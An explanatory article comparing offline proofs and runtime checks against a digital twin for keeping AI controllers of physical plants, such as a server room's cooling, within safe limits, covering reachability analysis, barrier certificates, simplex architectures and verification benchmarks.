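# Proving an AI controller safe in advance, or checking each action against a digital twin

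## The two approaches and the model they both rely on

An AI system can run a physical facility, such as a data centre's cooling plant, by reading its sensors and adjusting its equipment every few minutes. A bad adjustment can ruin machines or hurt people, so engineers want some assurance that the system will keep the facility within safe limits. One approach is an *offline proof*, a mathematical argument made before deployment that the AI system and the modelled facility together never reach an unsafe state. The other is a *runtime check*, in which the AI system only proposes actions, and a model of the facility, updated with live measurements, tests each proposal before the equipment carries it out.

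Control engineers call the physical system they want to steer the *plant*. Sensors measure the plant, a controller turns the measurements into an action, a device such as a valve or fan carries it out, and the sensors measure again. The time between one action and the next is the *control interval*. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) write this loop in a general form, in which the plant's next state is a function of its present state, the action, and disturbances that the controller does not choose. The controller is a rule that picks an action based on the state. They note that engineers may know the function for the next state only in part or not at all.

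An *AI controller* is a rule of this kind that a computer has learned from data. The method is often reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and training favours those that score highly. The resulting controller may be very good at saving energy but have no guarantee of safety. Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees that come with each family of learning methods, and for reinforcement learning without a model of the plant they list "none intrinsic". Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, argue that nobody can verify a learning system upfront, because its behaviour is unknown in advance and often partly random. That argument applies fully only while the system is still learning. Once training stops, the controller is a fixed function, however large, so a proof about it is at least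 conceivable.

A runtime check avoids the difficulty because it doesn't require proving the AI controller safe. The check is part of a *safety filter*, which *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines as an automatic process that monitors a system in operation and modifies an intended action when necessary to prevent a catastrophic failure. The filter needs no knowledge of how the controller works. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) consider this a main advantage because engineers can retrain or replace the controller without repeating the safety analysis, and a more complicated controller does not make the analysis harder. They also warn against treating the filter as a substitute for any confidence in the controller.

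### What makes a model a digital twin

The model behind a runtime check can be a *digital twin*, a model of one plant that is kept up to date with measurements from that plant. The term emerged from planning work at NASA around 2010. In *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology* (2025), written for the US standards institute NIST, Voas, Mell and colleagues found that the term still had no agreed definition.

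The US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) gives a demanding definition of a digital twin: a set of virtual constructs that copies the structure, context and behavior of a natural, engineered or social system. The twin "is dynamically updated with data from its physical twin", can predict, and informs decisions that have value. The committee took most of this from an older definition by aerospace engineers and added a sentence that makes the two-way interaction between the virtual and the physical central.

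In one direction, measurements from the plant correct the model's parameters and help estimate quantities that no sensor measures. In the other, the model's predictions change what happens in the plant, either automatically or through an operator who acts on them. A plain digital model, such as an ordinary simulator, exchanges no data with its physical counterpart, according to *Digital Twins*. If an engineer builds a simulator from the drawings of a server room and somebody later stacks boxes in front of a vent, the real room warms faster, but the simulator keeps producing the same figures. A twin's software would compare those figures with the thermometer readings and adjust them.

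The definition allows a twin to be simple. The National Academies' committee says a twin should be fit for purpose, with a level of detail that suits the decision and the available computing power. It notes that published twins range from close replicas to simplified versions.

When a twin serves as a check, it sends back to the plant a verdict on a proposed action. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes such an arrangement for computing facilities. An optimising program proposes where to place computing jobs and how to route data, and a twin simulates every proposal to check power balance, temperature and other limits. If a proposal fails, the optimiser tries again with a tighter constraint. The simulation is needed because the optimiser uses a simplified model that leaves out heat flow and brief power spikes. It adds a delay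 to every control cycle.

### A server room in round numbers

A small example makes the rest easier to follow. Its numbers are invented, and chosen to keep the arithmetic light. A server room has one temperature. Each minute it warms by 0.01 °C for every kilowatt by which the heat from the servers exceeds the cooling:

next temperature = present temperature + 0.01 × (heat − cooling)

The servers give off at most 120 kW of heat. Once a minute, the AI controller sets the cooling, which it can raise or lower by at most 20 kW each time. The temperature must never exceed 27 °C. The state consists of the room's temperature and its current cooling level. Both are needed to predict how the room's temperature can change, because each change in cooling is limited.

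Real installations are fairly similar to this. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) model a data centre where the air entering the servers must stay between 18 and 27 °C, and they put typical control intervals on the order of minutes. Humidity must also stay within bounds, and an AI controller sets water temperature, air temperature and fan speeds together.

The heat is the disturbance in the example, and only its upper bound is known. Hsu and colleagues call a guarantee *robust* if it holds for every disturbance within the stated bounds, and *probabilistic* if it holds with a stated probability. The calculations below take the robust approach and assume 120 kW of heat every minute, even if the servers are idling.

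### Why the next reading is not enough

Suppose the room is at 25.5 °C with 60 kW of cooling, and the AI controller proposes to drop to 40 kW to save electricity. At worst, heat then exceeds cooling by 80 kW, and the next reading is 26.3 °C. That is below the limit, so a check of only the next reading would allow the action.

Cooling is now at 40 kW and can rise by only 20 kW a minute. Even if the controller starts raising it at once, to 60, 80 and then 100 kW, the room warms by another 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 °C, giving readings of 26.9, 27.3 and 27.5 °C. The warming stops only when cooling reaches 120 kW. The room first exceeds the limit at the third reading, so a check with a *horizon* of two minutes, meaning one that predicts two minutes ahead, would also have missed it.

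At 26.3 °C with 40 kW of cooling, the room is still within its limit, but it will exceed 27 °C whatever the controller does. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the same situation with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time. They calculate that a vehicle whose maximum deceleration is one unit can still stop if the square of its speed is no more than twice its distance from the wall. In the server room, the margin below 27 °C corresponds to the distance, and the shortfall in cooling to the speed.

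A *recoverable state* is one from which some sequence of actions keeps the plant safe forever. Researchers who build runtime checks usually use a narrower definition that depends on one way of recovering. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) fix a backup policy, a time span, and a final set of states in which the policy can keep the plant safe indefinitely. Their recoverable set contains every starting state from which the backup policy stays within the limits throughout the time span and ends in the final set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) applies this type of test, with a fixed number of recovery steps, to the state that the learned action would lead to.

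In the server room, the obvious backup is to raise cooling by 20 kW every minute until it reaches 120 kW. No recovery is faster, so the broad and narrow notions pick out the same states. They would pick out different states if the backup added only 10 kW a minute. Holding cooling at 60 kW in a room at 25.5 °C would then lead to a predicted peak of 27.6 °C, and the check would reject this action even though it is safe, because the faster recovery peaks at 26.7 °C.

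### The safety test

The peak has a simple formula. Suppose an action leaves cooling short of 120 kW by n steps of 20 kW, where n is a whole number. In the coming minute the room warms by at most 0.01 × 20 × n = 0.2 × n degrees. If cooling then rises as fast as it can, the shortfall is n − 1 steps in the following minute, then n − 2, and so on down to zero. The total warming is 0.2 × (n + (n − 1) + … + 1), and since the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n × (n + 1) / 2, this comes to 0.1 × n × (n + 1). The action is safe exactly when

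present temperature + 0.1 × n × (n + 1) ≤ 27

For the proposed drop to 40 kW, n is 4 and the left-hand side is 25.5 + 2.0 = 27.5, so the action fails. The modelled temperature moves in a straight line within each minute, so it cannot peak between two readings. Hsu and colleagues point out that models that advance in steps can miss such peaks.

| Cooling after the action | n | Warming still to come, at worst | Hottest room in which the action passes |
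|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kW | 0 | 0.0 °C | 27.0 °C |
| 100 kW | 1 | 0.2 °C | 26.8 °C |
| 80 kW | 2 | 0.6 °C | 26.4 °C |
| 60 kW | 3 | 1.2 °C | 25.8 °C |
| 40 kW | 4 | 2.0 °C | 25.0 °C |
| 20 kW | 5 | 3.0 °C | 24.0 °C |
| 0 kW | 6 | 4.2 °C | 22.8 °C |

The formula covers only a few minutes, but safety can be extended indefinitely using an *invariant set*, a set of states that the controlled plant never leaves once it is inside. In the server room, if the controller leaves the cooling unchanged, all states with 120 kW of cooling and a temperature of at most 27 °C form one such set. Heat never exceeds cooling in these states, so the temperature cannot rise. Any recovery that ends in this set within the limit is therefore safe from then on, without further simulation.

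The recoverable states also form an invariant set, provided the controller takes only actions that pass the test. Suppose an action with shortfall n passes at temperature T. One minute later the room is at most at T + 0.2 × n. If the controller now raises cooling by one step, the new peak is at most T + 0.2 × n + 0.1 × (n − 1) × n, which equals T + 0.1 × n × (n + 1), the same as before. So whenever one action has passed, a passing action will be available the next minute (if n is already zero, the controller keeps cooling at 120 kW). Hobbs and colleagues call the largest such set the viability kernel, and Hsu and colleagues call it the maximal safe set. Smaller invariant sets are usually easy to find but less useful. A robot that never moves will never collide with anything, as Hsu and colleagues remark, but it would be of little use.

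### Every state, or only the present one

An offline proof shows that the AI controller's action satisfies the inequality in every state the controller could meet, whereas a runtime check evaluates the inequality only for the current state and the proposed action.

If the thermometer reads in tenths of a degree from 18 to 27 °C and cooling has the seven levels in the table, the room has 637 states. A computer could run the AI controller on all of them in moments. It could also use reachability methods to find the states that can arise from the permitted starting states, and skip the rest. But the number of states grows very quickly with the size of the plant. Twenty measured quantities with ten values each make 10 to the power of 20 combinations, so a proof has to cover them in large groups rather than one by one, while the runtime check still only has to handle one state at a time.

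The table is an example of a middle course, in which engineers work out the safe region in advance and the system only looks up the present state during operation. Hobbs and colleagues call this the explicit approach, while the implicit approach simulates a recovery from the present state each time. Könighofer and colleagues note that in large environments the advance analysis takes very long and fills huge databases, and that it may be impossible where the surroundings change or are partly unknown. One alternative they discuss uses the time between two decisions to analyse only the next few steps, but the computation is not guaranteed to finish in time.

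A check of the present state proves correspondingly less. Kim and colleagues stress that the certificate from one such method is local. It covers only the predicted path that the filter tested, and does not establish that the backup could rescue the plant from every state within the limits. That is enough for the server room because of the argument that one passing action leads to another. This argument is a small offline proof about the backup and the room, and does not involve the AI controller. So a runtime check with a lasting guarantee still needs some proof in advance, but about something much simpler than a neural network. Guaranteed Safe AI, a research framework built around a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, can accommodate both advance proofs and runtime checks.

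Both approaches, however, depend on the model being accurate. Every line of the derivation used the figures 0.01, 120 and 20. If the real room warms faster, or a worn valve lets cooling rise by only 10 kW a minute, the proof is still mathematically valid and the check still approves actions, but the servers may overheat. Hobbs and colleagues note that real systems deviate from their models, and that guarantees derived from a model no longer hold when the deviation is significant. In reply to the complaint that engineers are promising absolute safety, Hsu and colleagues say that a guarantee sets out conditions under which a system will not suffer a specified kind of failure.

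The two approaches differ in how they handle a change in the plant. An offline proof relies on the model the engineers had when they finished it, so a new figure for the warming rate can mean redoing the whole proof. Hobbs and colleagues observe that a check that simulates recoveries needs only updated simulation parameters, although its forecasts become more sensitive to noise the longer the recovery takes. Updating the parameters does not ensure that they are right. The National Academies' committee distinguishes *verification*, which is checking whether a program solves the model's equations correctly, from *validation*, which is assessing how well the model represents the real world for its intended use. It concludes that both must continue for a digital twin as long as the plant and its data keep changing.

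## Proving a controller safe before it runs

An offline proof has to cover the AI controller and the plant together. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) point out that engineers can rarely specify what a neural network should do for every input, and usually have only a set of examples. But they can specify which states of the plant are unacceptable and try to prove that the plant never enters them.

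Properties of the controller alone, which researchers call *open-loop* properties, don't prove that the system is safe. A cooling controller might always raise cooling when the server room is above 26.5 °C, but the room could still overheat because cooling rises too slowly. A *closed-loop* proof accounts for how the controller's actions change the plant (the system being controlled) and how those changes affect the controller's next input.

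### Following a set of states forward

The usual method computes the *reachable set*, meaning all states the plant could get into from given starting states. A simulation follows one starting state at a time and can miss the one that ends in an accident. Reachability analysis follows a whole set at once, repeating these steps for every control interval:

1. Take the set of states the plant may be in, often a box with a lower and an upper bound for each quantity.
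2. Bound the actions that the AI controller could choose anywhere in that set.
3. Use the model to compute where those actions and the permitted disturbances can take the plant, including the states it passes through between two readings.
4. Enclose the result in a simple shape that is large enough to leave nothing out.
5. Test whether the enclosure overlaps the unsafe set. If it doesn't, start again from the enclosure.

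If no enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, the modelled plant cannot reach that set. An overlap does not prove that the modelled plant can reach it, because the overlapping part may contain only states that step 4 added.

For a neural network, step 2 is hard. The tutorial *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) explains that exact answers are possible for some common networks but often take too long to compute, so most methods compute bounds instead. The quickest method computes a lowest and a highest value for each neuron in one layer and uses these ranges to compute the next layer's. It ignores how neurons depend on each other. Suppose two neurons both compute the temperature minus 24, and the network subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0, but for a room between 24 and 26 °C, each neuron ranges from 0 to 2, so the method gives an output range of −2 to 2.

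Tighter methods bound each neuron with sloping lines instead of fixed ranges, but they require more computation. The analyst can also tighten the bounds by splitting the input set. In this example, treating 24 to 25 °C and 25 to 26 °C separately shrinks the bounds to −1 and 1. Everett stresses that looseness compounds in a closed loop, because a loose bound on one action enlarges the set of states from which the next step begins.

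### A policy that fails

In this example, a simple policy stands in for the server room's AI controller, which makes step 2 trivial. The policy lowers cooling by 20 kW whenever the room is below 25.2 °C and otherwise raises it by 20 kW, keeping cooling between 0 and 120 kW. We assume the thermometer rounds up to the next tenth of a degree, so the room is never hotter than the reading.

The room starts between 24.8 and 25.1 °C with 80 kW of cooling, and the servers may give off from 0 to 120 kW of heat. This whole range of temperatures is below 25.2 °C, so the policy lowers cooling to 60 kW. A minute later, the room is between 24.2 and 25.7 °C. This range includes temperatures on both sides of 25.2 °C, so the analysis splits it there. The policy raises cooling to 80 kW in the part at or above 25.2 °C and lowers it to 40 kW in the colder part.

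The hottest room in the colder part is at 25.1 °C. With 40 kW of cooling it can reach 25.9 °C. From there the policy raises cooling every minute, and the hottest possible readings are 26.5, 26.9 and 27.1 °C. The set has crossed the limit five minutes after the start, so the proof fails. A room can actually cross the limit this way, because one that starts at 25.1 °C follows exactly this path if the servers give off 60 kW in the first minute and 120 kW from then on.

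To find the faulty action, the analyst works backwards. At 26.9 °C with 80 kW of cooling, at 26.5 °C with 60 kW and at 25.9 °C with 40 kW, the policy is already raising cooling as fast as it can. The last state in which a different action would have helped is 25.1 °C with 60 kW, four minutes before the room overheated. Holding cooling at 60 kW would have led to a peak of 26.3 °C.

The room has only 637 states, so engineers can find all such mistakes by brute force. In 46 of the 567 recoverable states, the policy's action fails the safety test from the first section. All 46 are below 25.2 °C with at most 60 kW of cooling. The repair holds cooling steady in those states if that passes the test, and raises it otherwise. Lowering the policy's threshold from 25.2 to 22.9 °C instead would also be safe, but it would change the action in 161 states and waste electricity in most of them.

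### From a few minutes to for ever

A reachable set computed for 100 steps proves nothing about step 101, unless the set has stopped growing. Suppose every state the plant can be in at step 101 is already in the set for step 100. Applying the same controller and model to those states cannot lead to a state outside that set at step 102 or later. The set for step 100 is then an invariant set, and if the analysis has found no unsafe state up to that point, the safety proof holds for unlimited time.

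Dividing the state space into finitely many cells ensures that the set of reachable states eventually stops growing. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) do this for a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft. They work out which cells each cell can lead to within one step, then collect the cells reachable from the start until no new ones appear.

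Sometimes engineers can guess an invariant set and only need to confirm it. As the first section showed, the recoverable states form an invariant set as long as every action passes the safety test. Checking the repaired policy's action once in each of the 567 states therefore proves the policy safe forever, without simulation.

A *barrier certificate* expresses the same idea as a formula. It is a function of the state that is at most zero in every starting state and positive in every unsafe state, and that no permitted step can take from zero or below to a positive value. A plant that starts on the safe side of this barrier stays there. For the server room, let m be the number of 20 kW steps by which present cooling falls short of 120 kW. A suitable barrier is

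temperature + 0.1 × m × (m − 1) − 27

At 25.1 °C with 60 kW, m is 3 and the value is −1.3. After the faulty policy lowers cooling, the room can be at 25.9 °C with m equal to 4, and the value is +0.1. The system crosses the barrier three minutes before the room exceeds 27 °C, and checking single steps is enough to expose the fault. Such a function is hard to find for a complicated plant. Researchers now often train a second neural network as the certificate, but they have to verify that network too.

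Theorem provers can also give permanent guarantees. They work on *hybrid systems*, in which continuous motion alternates with discrete decisions, and derive conclusions by symbolic logic instead of computing sets. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) start from a proved *control envelope*, a rule that specifies which actions are safe in which states. They then only have to show that the network's action always satisfies the rule. The safety test for the server room is such an envelope. Teuber and colleagues argue that this method can be more efficient than computing reachable sets, because the analysis of the network doesn't have to include the plant's motion. However, someone must first find and prove the envelope. Teuber and colleagues tested the method on a system that keeps aircraft apart vertically. *Verification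 of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies a theorem prover to a car.

### The collision-avoidance networks

Much of this field developed around ACAS Xu, a system that advises an unmanned aircraft to turn left, turn right or carry on when another aircraft comes near. The original design stored the advice in tables of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for older aircraft computers. Researchers replaced the tables with 45 small neural networks that needed about 3 megabytes. Many papers then proved open-loop properties of these networks, for example that they advise a turn when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

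Proofs about actual collisions came later and at first covered narrow cases. Clavière and colleagues fixed the speeds at 700 and 600 feet per second and put both aircraft at the same altitude. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to cover the full range of speeds. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favoured the system.

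They worked backwards from collisions. They divided all collision states into about 1.27 million pieces and, for each piece, computed second by second which earlier states could have led to it, looking for a path that began with the aircraft out of range. To avoid having to bound the networks' outputs, they changed the system to round its inputs to a grid, so that a computer could find the output at each grid point by running the network. Whenever the rounded system failed, they replayed the encounter on the original networks.

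The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the original networks also led to collisions. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. Bak and Tran did prove the system safe for fast aircraft (1,000 to 1,200 feet per second), but only with rounded inputs. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. At speeds just below that range, they found another collision using the original networks.

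They also measured how well simulation would have done. In encounters where the aircraft were closing vertically, batches of 1.5 million random simulations produced an average of 0.07 collisions each. Most batches therefore produced none, and an engineer who relied on a single batch would probably have concluded that such encounters were safe. None of the 150 million runs of this type produced a collision in which the aircraft flew faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 964.

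*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a hybrid that still uses the tables, storing selected entries alongside the network. A checking module checks the stored entries first and uses the network only when it finds no match. In an earlier study of this design for horizontal manoeuvres, the networks agreed with the full table on about 95 to 96% of inputs. A controller that matches the table is as safe as the table, but this does not prove that no collision can occur.

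### What tools can prove in 2026

An annual competition for closed-loop proofs gives a good picture of the state of the art. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. Four programs (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) tried 12 benchmark problems on the same 64-core server. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Task | Quantities in the state | Time covered | Result |
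|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a car at a safe distance | 6 | 5 s | All four proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set height | 12 | 5 s | CORA 33 s, CROWN-Reach 58 min, JuliaReach failed |
| Keep a double pendulum within bounds | 4 | 1 s | CROWN-Reach 67 s, JuliaReach 14 min, CORA failed |
| Steer a robot past an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | CROWN-Reach 135 s, CORA 412 s, JuliaReach failed |
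| The same, with training for robustness | 4 | 6 s | All four proved it, in 2 to 33 s |
| Limit a spacecraft's speed while docking | 4 | 40 s | CORA and JuliaReach failed |

The networks in the competition have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. None of the problems covers more than 40 seconds, so a successful proof applies only to the near future. Sasaki and colleagues found that the list of solved problems had hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach had become much faster on several of them.

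Size alone does not explain which problems are hard. The quadrotor has three times as many state variables as the docking spacecraft, yet two programs solved it. Docking has simple dynamics, but its speed limit depends nonlinearly on distance. CORA's simulations of docking looked stable, while the set of reachable states it computed grew out of control. Training can also greatly affect how long CORA takes. On the robot task, it needed 412 seconds for the conventionally trained network and about 2 seconds for one trained on whole sets of inputs instead of single points.

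Some of the failures were real faults in the controllers. In a vertical version of the collision-avoidance problem, two programs analyzed the case where the pilot always picks the worst acceleration the advice allows. They proved the system safe for one of four initial rates of descent and found violations for the other three.

### Repairing a controller with its failed proof

When a proof fails, the controller can be retrained on the failing cases and checked again, but retraining can introduce new faults elsewhere, and the cycle isn't guaranteed to end. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative called ReachECO, which uses the failed analysis to decide what to change.

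ReachECO works for controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. Kresse and colleagues use *differentiable weightless controllers*, which consist mainly of small lookup tables. Ordinary gradient-based training can produce them, and they translate exactly into digital circuits. Because the action in each cell is known, ReachECO doesn't need to bound a network's outputs. The remaining looseness comes from the model of the plant and from the boxes.

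The procedure automates the backward reasoning used above for the server room. It computes reachable boxes forward until one fails, then looks for other actions that would keep the plant safe from that box. If it finds none, it moves back one step and looks for an action there after which the plant can be kept safe for one step longer. It repeats this, going back to the start if necessary. It also records states from which it has shown that no available action can prevent a failure, so that later searches can avoid them.

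Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same cell. A constraint solver therefore searches for one set of actions that satisfies every repair and stays close to the original controller. ReachECO then resumes the forward proof from the earliest step that the changes affect. It returns either "unknown" or a controller proved safe, up to a chosen horizon or forever. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends if the horizon and the numbers of cells and actions are finite.

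In the first of ReachECO's three test tasks, adaptive cruise control (ACC), a car must not hit a vehicle ahead that moves at constant speed. Before repair, the five controllers crashed in 12 to 33% of test runs. After repair, all five had permanent safety proofs for about 96% of the recoverable states (those from which a crash can still be avoided) in which the car is closing in from less than 100 metres. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, so the repair did not reduce performance here. Repair and proof took about 19 seconds when ReachECO was given only the definition of a crash, and about 2 seconds when it was also given the exact set of unrecoverable states. The model allows braking at 100 metres per second squared, roughly ten times the acceleration of gravity, so the result is about the method, not any real car.

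The second task, Docking2D, uses the spacecraft from the competition with a larger starting region. ReachECO proved that three controllers keep the spacecraft safe until it docks, following the sets for more than 850 steps. This took between 15 minutes and a little over an hour. One controller needed no changes and another needed changes in five cells. The third had broken the speed limit in about a quarter of test runs from the starting region, and needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001 per cent of the total. This does not solve the competition's problem, which requires a proof about a given conventional network, because Kresse and colleagues trained their own controllers, of a type that is easier to verify.

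In the third task, Car2D, a car steers around two obstacles. The original controller had no accidents in 1,000 test runs, but its proof failed at the third step. ReachECO changed only 39 cells and obtained a proof in 42 seconds. Test runs almost never visited some of the changed cells. Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the original controller would have caused rare accidents in these cells or whether the enlarged boxes caused a false alarm.

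They write that, once repaired, such a controller needs no safety reasoning during operation and no separate backup controller, because the corrections are part of its circuit. This is true within the model, but if the vehicle ahead brakes, the ACC proof no longer applies, and nothing in the circuit would detect this.

### False alarms, size and retraining

Kresse and colleagues cite a 1995 result that no algorithm can decide, for sufficiently general classes of hybrid systems, whether a system will reach an unsafe state. In practice, tools somewhat overestimate the set of states the system can reach, and they sometimes return "unknown".

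Oversized sets cause false alarms. In the repaired server-room policy, holding cooling at 60 kW in a room at 25.1 °C is safe, with a true peak of 26.3 °C. Suppose the analysis rounds temperatures up to whole degrees after every minute. The highest temperature in the set is rounded from 25.7 to 26 °C, then from 26.4 to 27 °C, and then reaches 27.2 °C, which is over the limit. If the analysis rounds up to half degrees, the rounded values are 26.0, 26.5 and 27.0 °C, and the action passes. Finer boxes remove false alarms but require more computation.

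These errors build up with every control step. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues note that acting more often usually improves a controller's performance but makes it harder to prove safe. Buildings have an advantage here because a controller that acts once a minute takes 60 steps in an hour, compared with 36,000 for one that acts ten times a second.

A more serious obstacle is that the number of states grows with each added quantity. In the docking task, four quantities already gave more than 330 million cells. Reachability analysis helps by visiting only the cells the plant can reach, but all three ReachECO tasks have four quantities or fewer. Kresse and colleagues call higher-dimensional plants the most important remaining challenge. A data centre with hundreds of sensors is far outside this range unless engineers can describe its safety with a few quantities, or split it into parts and prove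 each one safe separately.

Retraining is a problem even for small plants, because a proof covers one particular controller and more training can change the action in any state. Kresse and colleagues repeatedly retrained and re-verified controllers for the ACC task. With lookup-table controllers this took 25 seconds, and the final controller behaved differently from the original in 97% of states. With conventional networks and the envelope method, it took about half an hour on average and changed the behaviour in 48% of states. ReachECO, given the same knowledge of the hopeless states, took 2 seconds and changed the behaviour in 8% of states.

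Half an hour of computing is acceptable for a controller that engineers retrain every month. The greater risk is that the new controller's proof fails and delays its release. An envelope or barrier defined independently of the controller reduces the work, because it remains valid after retraining as long as the model of the plant does. For the server room, engineers would run the new controller on the 567 recoverable states and check each action against the same inequality as before. A certificate trained together with one controller saves less work, since engineers may have to adjust and recheck it whenever the controller changes.

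## Simplex architectures: switching to a backup controller

Sha, Seto and colleagues developed the *simplex architecture* in the 1990s for trying out new control software on a plant that has to keep running. An unproven high-performance controller, which today may be an AI controller, normally operates the plant. A *backup controller* is simpler and often less efficient, but engineers have proved that it keeps the plant safe if it takes over in any of a known set of states. A *decision module*, which they also have to prove correct, switches control to the backup before the plant can leave that set. Retraining the AI controller requires no new proof, because the proofs cover only the backup controller and the decision module.

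*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) calls an action unrecoverable if, within one control interval, it would take the plant to a state from which the backup cannot guarantee safety. The paper's example is a small rover whose backup brakes as hard as it can. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover needs 0.2 metres to stop. The safety rule also requires a gap of 0.2 metres after stopping and 0.01 metres for what the sensors might miss, so at top speed the nearest obstacle must be at least 0.41 metres away. The decision module simulates the proposed action for a tenth of a second and switches to the backup if the result breaks this rule.

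### Deriving the switching rule offline

If a plant and its limits are both linear, engineers can compute the backup and the switching rule together. A plant is linear if its next state is a weighted sum of its present quantities and the action. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that the problem then becomes a *linear matrix inequality*, which standard software can solve.

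The method looks for a quadratic function V of the state that decreases whenever the backup is in control. The states where V is at most 1 then form an invariant set. If that set lies within the limits, the backup is safe from anywhere inside it, and the decision module only has to switch when the AI controller's action would push V above 1.

Hobbs and colleagues give an example with two quantities, a position x and a velocity v, which must both stay between −1 and 1. The backup applies an acceleration of −x − v, and the function is

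V = 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v²

Under the backup controller, V changes at a rate of −0.2x² − 2v², which is negative everywhere except at rest in the centre. The ellipse V = 1 extends to about 0.92 in position and 0.96 in velocity, so it fits within the limits. It leaves out some safe states. For example, V is 1.26 when the system is at position 0.95 and moving back towards the centre at speed 0.5, but the backup would keep it within the limits from there.

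In a linear plant, requiring V to decrease everywhere reduces to one condition on the plant's coefficients. In a nonlinear plant, such as a turning aircraft, no single such condition covers all states. Mehmood and colleagues note that engineers have no direct way to construct a trusted backup and switching rule for nonlinear plants, and that this has kept the original design from being used more widely. The server room's rule could be found by adding up a short series by hand only because the room is so simple.

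### Black-Box Simplex

Mehmood and colleagues' answer is to drop the proof about the backup. In their *Black-Box Simplex*, neither controller has to be correct, and the decision module checks a complete plan at every step instead. One control interval runs as follows:

1. The AI controller proposes an action for the present state.
2. The backup extends this action into a sequence of commands that begins with it and ends somewhere safe.
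3. The decision module tests the sequence on a model of the plant. If the model has no disturbances, one simulation is enough. Otherwise the module computes a reachable set.
4. If the sequence passes, it replaces the one in store. If it fails, or the test does not finish in time, the module keeps the old one.
5. The decision module carries out the first command of the stored sequence and deletes it. It never deletes the last remaining command, but repeats it for as long as necessary.

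A sequence of commands passes only if it is *permanently safe*, meaning that the plant stays within its limits under every permitted disturbance, both during the sequence and while the last command repeats forever. For example, a car might pull over and stop, or a group of aircraft might fly in separate circles.

By the safety theorem, the plant stays within its limits whatever the two controllers output, provided that the system starts with a permanently safe sequence in store and the decision module accepts only permanently safe ones. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. If the stored sequence is permanently safe from the current state, the decision module either keeps it or replaces it with another permanently safe sequence. After the first command, the plant is still within its limits, and the remaining commands are permanently safe from the new state. The stored sequence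 is therefore permanently safe at every step.

A decision module that refuses every proposal also satisfies this theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second one about *transparency*, which gives three conditions under which the AI controller's action is always the one carried out:

- Every action the AI controller proposes is recoverable, meaning that a permanently safe continuation exists.
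- The backup always finds a permanently safe sequence starting with the AI controller's action if there is one.
- The decision module accepts every permanently safe sequence.

The proof chains these together. A safe continuation exists, so the backup finds one, the module accepts it, and its first command is the AI controller's action. The system is therefore safe with any backup, but it needs a good one to perform well. For example, a backup that raised the server room's cooling by only 10 kW a minute would cause false refusals, as in the first section, but it could not overheat the room.

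Both theorems assume that the model is accurate. The stored commands are also fixed in advance and cannot respond to later measurements, so they have to be safe for every disturbance that might occur in the meantime. This restriction does no harm in the server room, where raising the cooling as fast as possible is the best recovery whatever the servers do. In a plant that needs constant correction, the range of possible states can widen with every step until no fixed sequence of commands passes the safety check.

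### The server room with a stored recovery

Suppose the server room was at 25.0 °C a minute ago, when the AI controller set the cooling to 60 kW. The decision module approved and stored the sequence 60, 80, 100, 120 kW, and carried out the first command. The servers gave off 110 kW of heat, so the room is now at 25.5 °C, and the 80, 100 and 120 kW commands are still stored.

The AI controller now proposes 40 kW. The backup controller extends this to the sequence 40, 60, 80, 100, 120 kW, and the decision module computes the highest temperature reading that could follow each command.

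| Minute | Proposed cooling | Hottest reading | Stored cooling | Hottest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 kW | 26.3 °C | 80 kW | 25.9 °C |
| 2 | 60 kW | 26.9 °C | 100 kW | 26.1 °C |
| 3 | 80 kW | 27.3 °C | 120 kW | 26.1 °C |
| 4 | 100 kW | 27.5 °C | 120 kW | 26.1 °C |
| 5 | 120 kW | 27.5 °C | 120 kW | 26.1 °C |

The proposed sequence would heat the room above 27 °C in the third minute, so the module rejects it and sets the cooling to 80 kW. The room then reaches 26.1 °C at most. If both controllers crashed at this point, the module would still carry out the remaining commands and then hold the cooling at 120 kW, which would waste electricity but keep the servers safe.

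The AI controller can regain control a minute later. If the servers give off only 60 kW, the room cools to 25.3 °C, and a proposal to return to 60 kW of cooling passes because the predicted peak is 26.5 °C. If they give off the full 120 kW, the room reaches 25.9 °C, and the same proposal fails because the predicted peak is 27.1 °C.

### Tests with robots and aircraft

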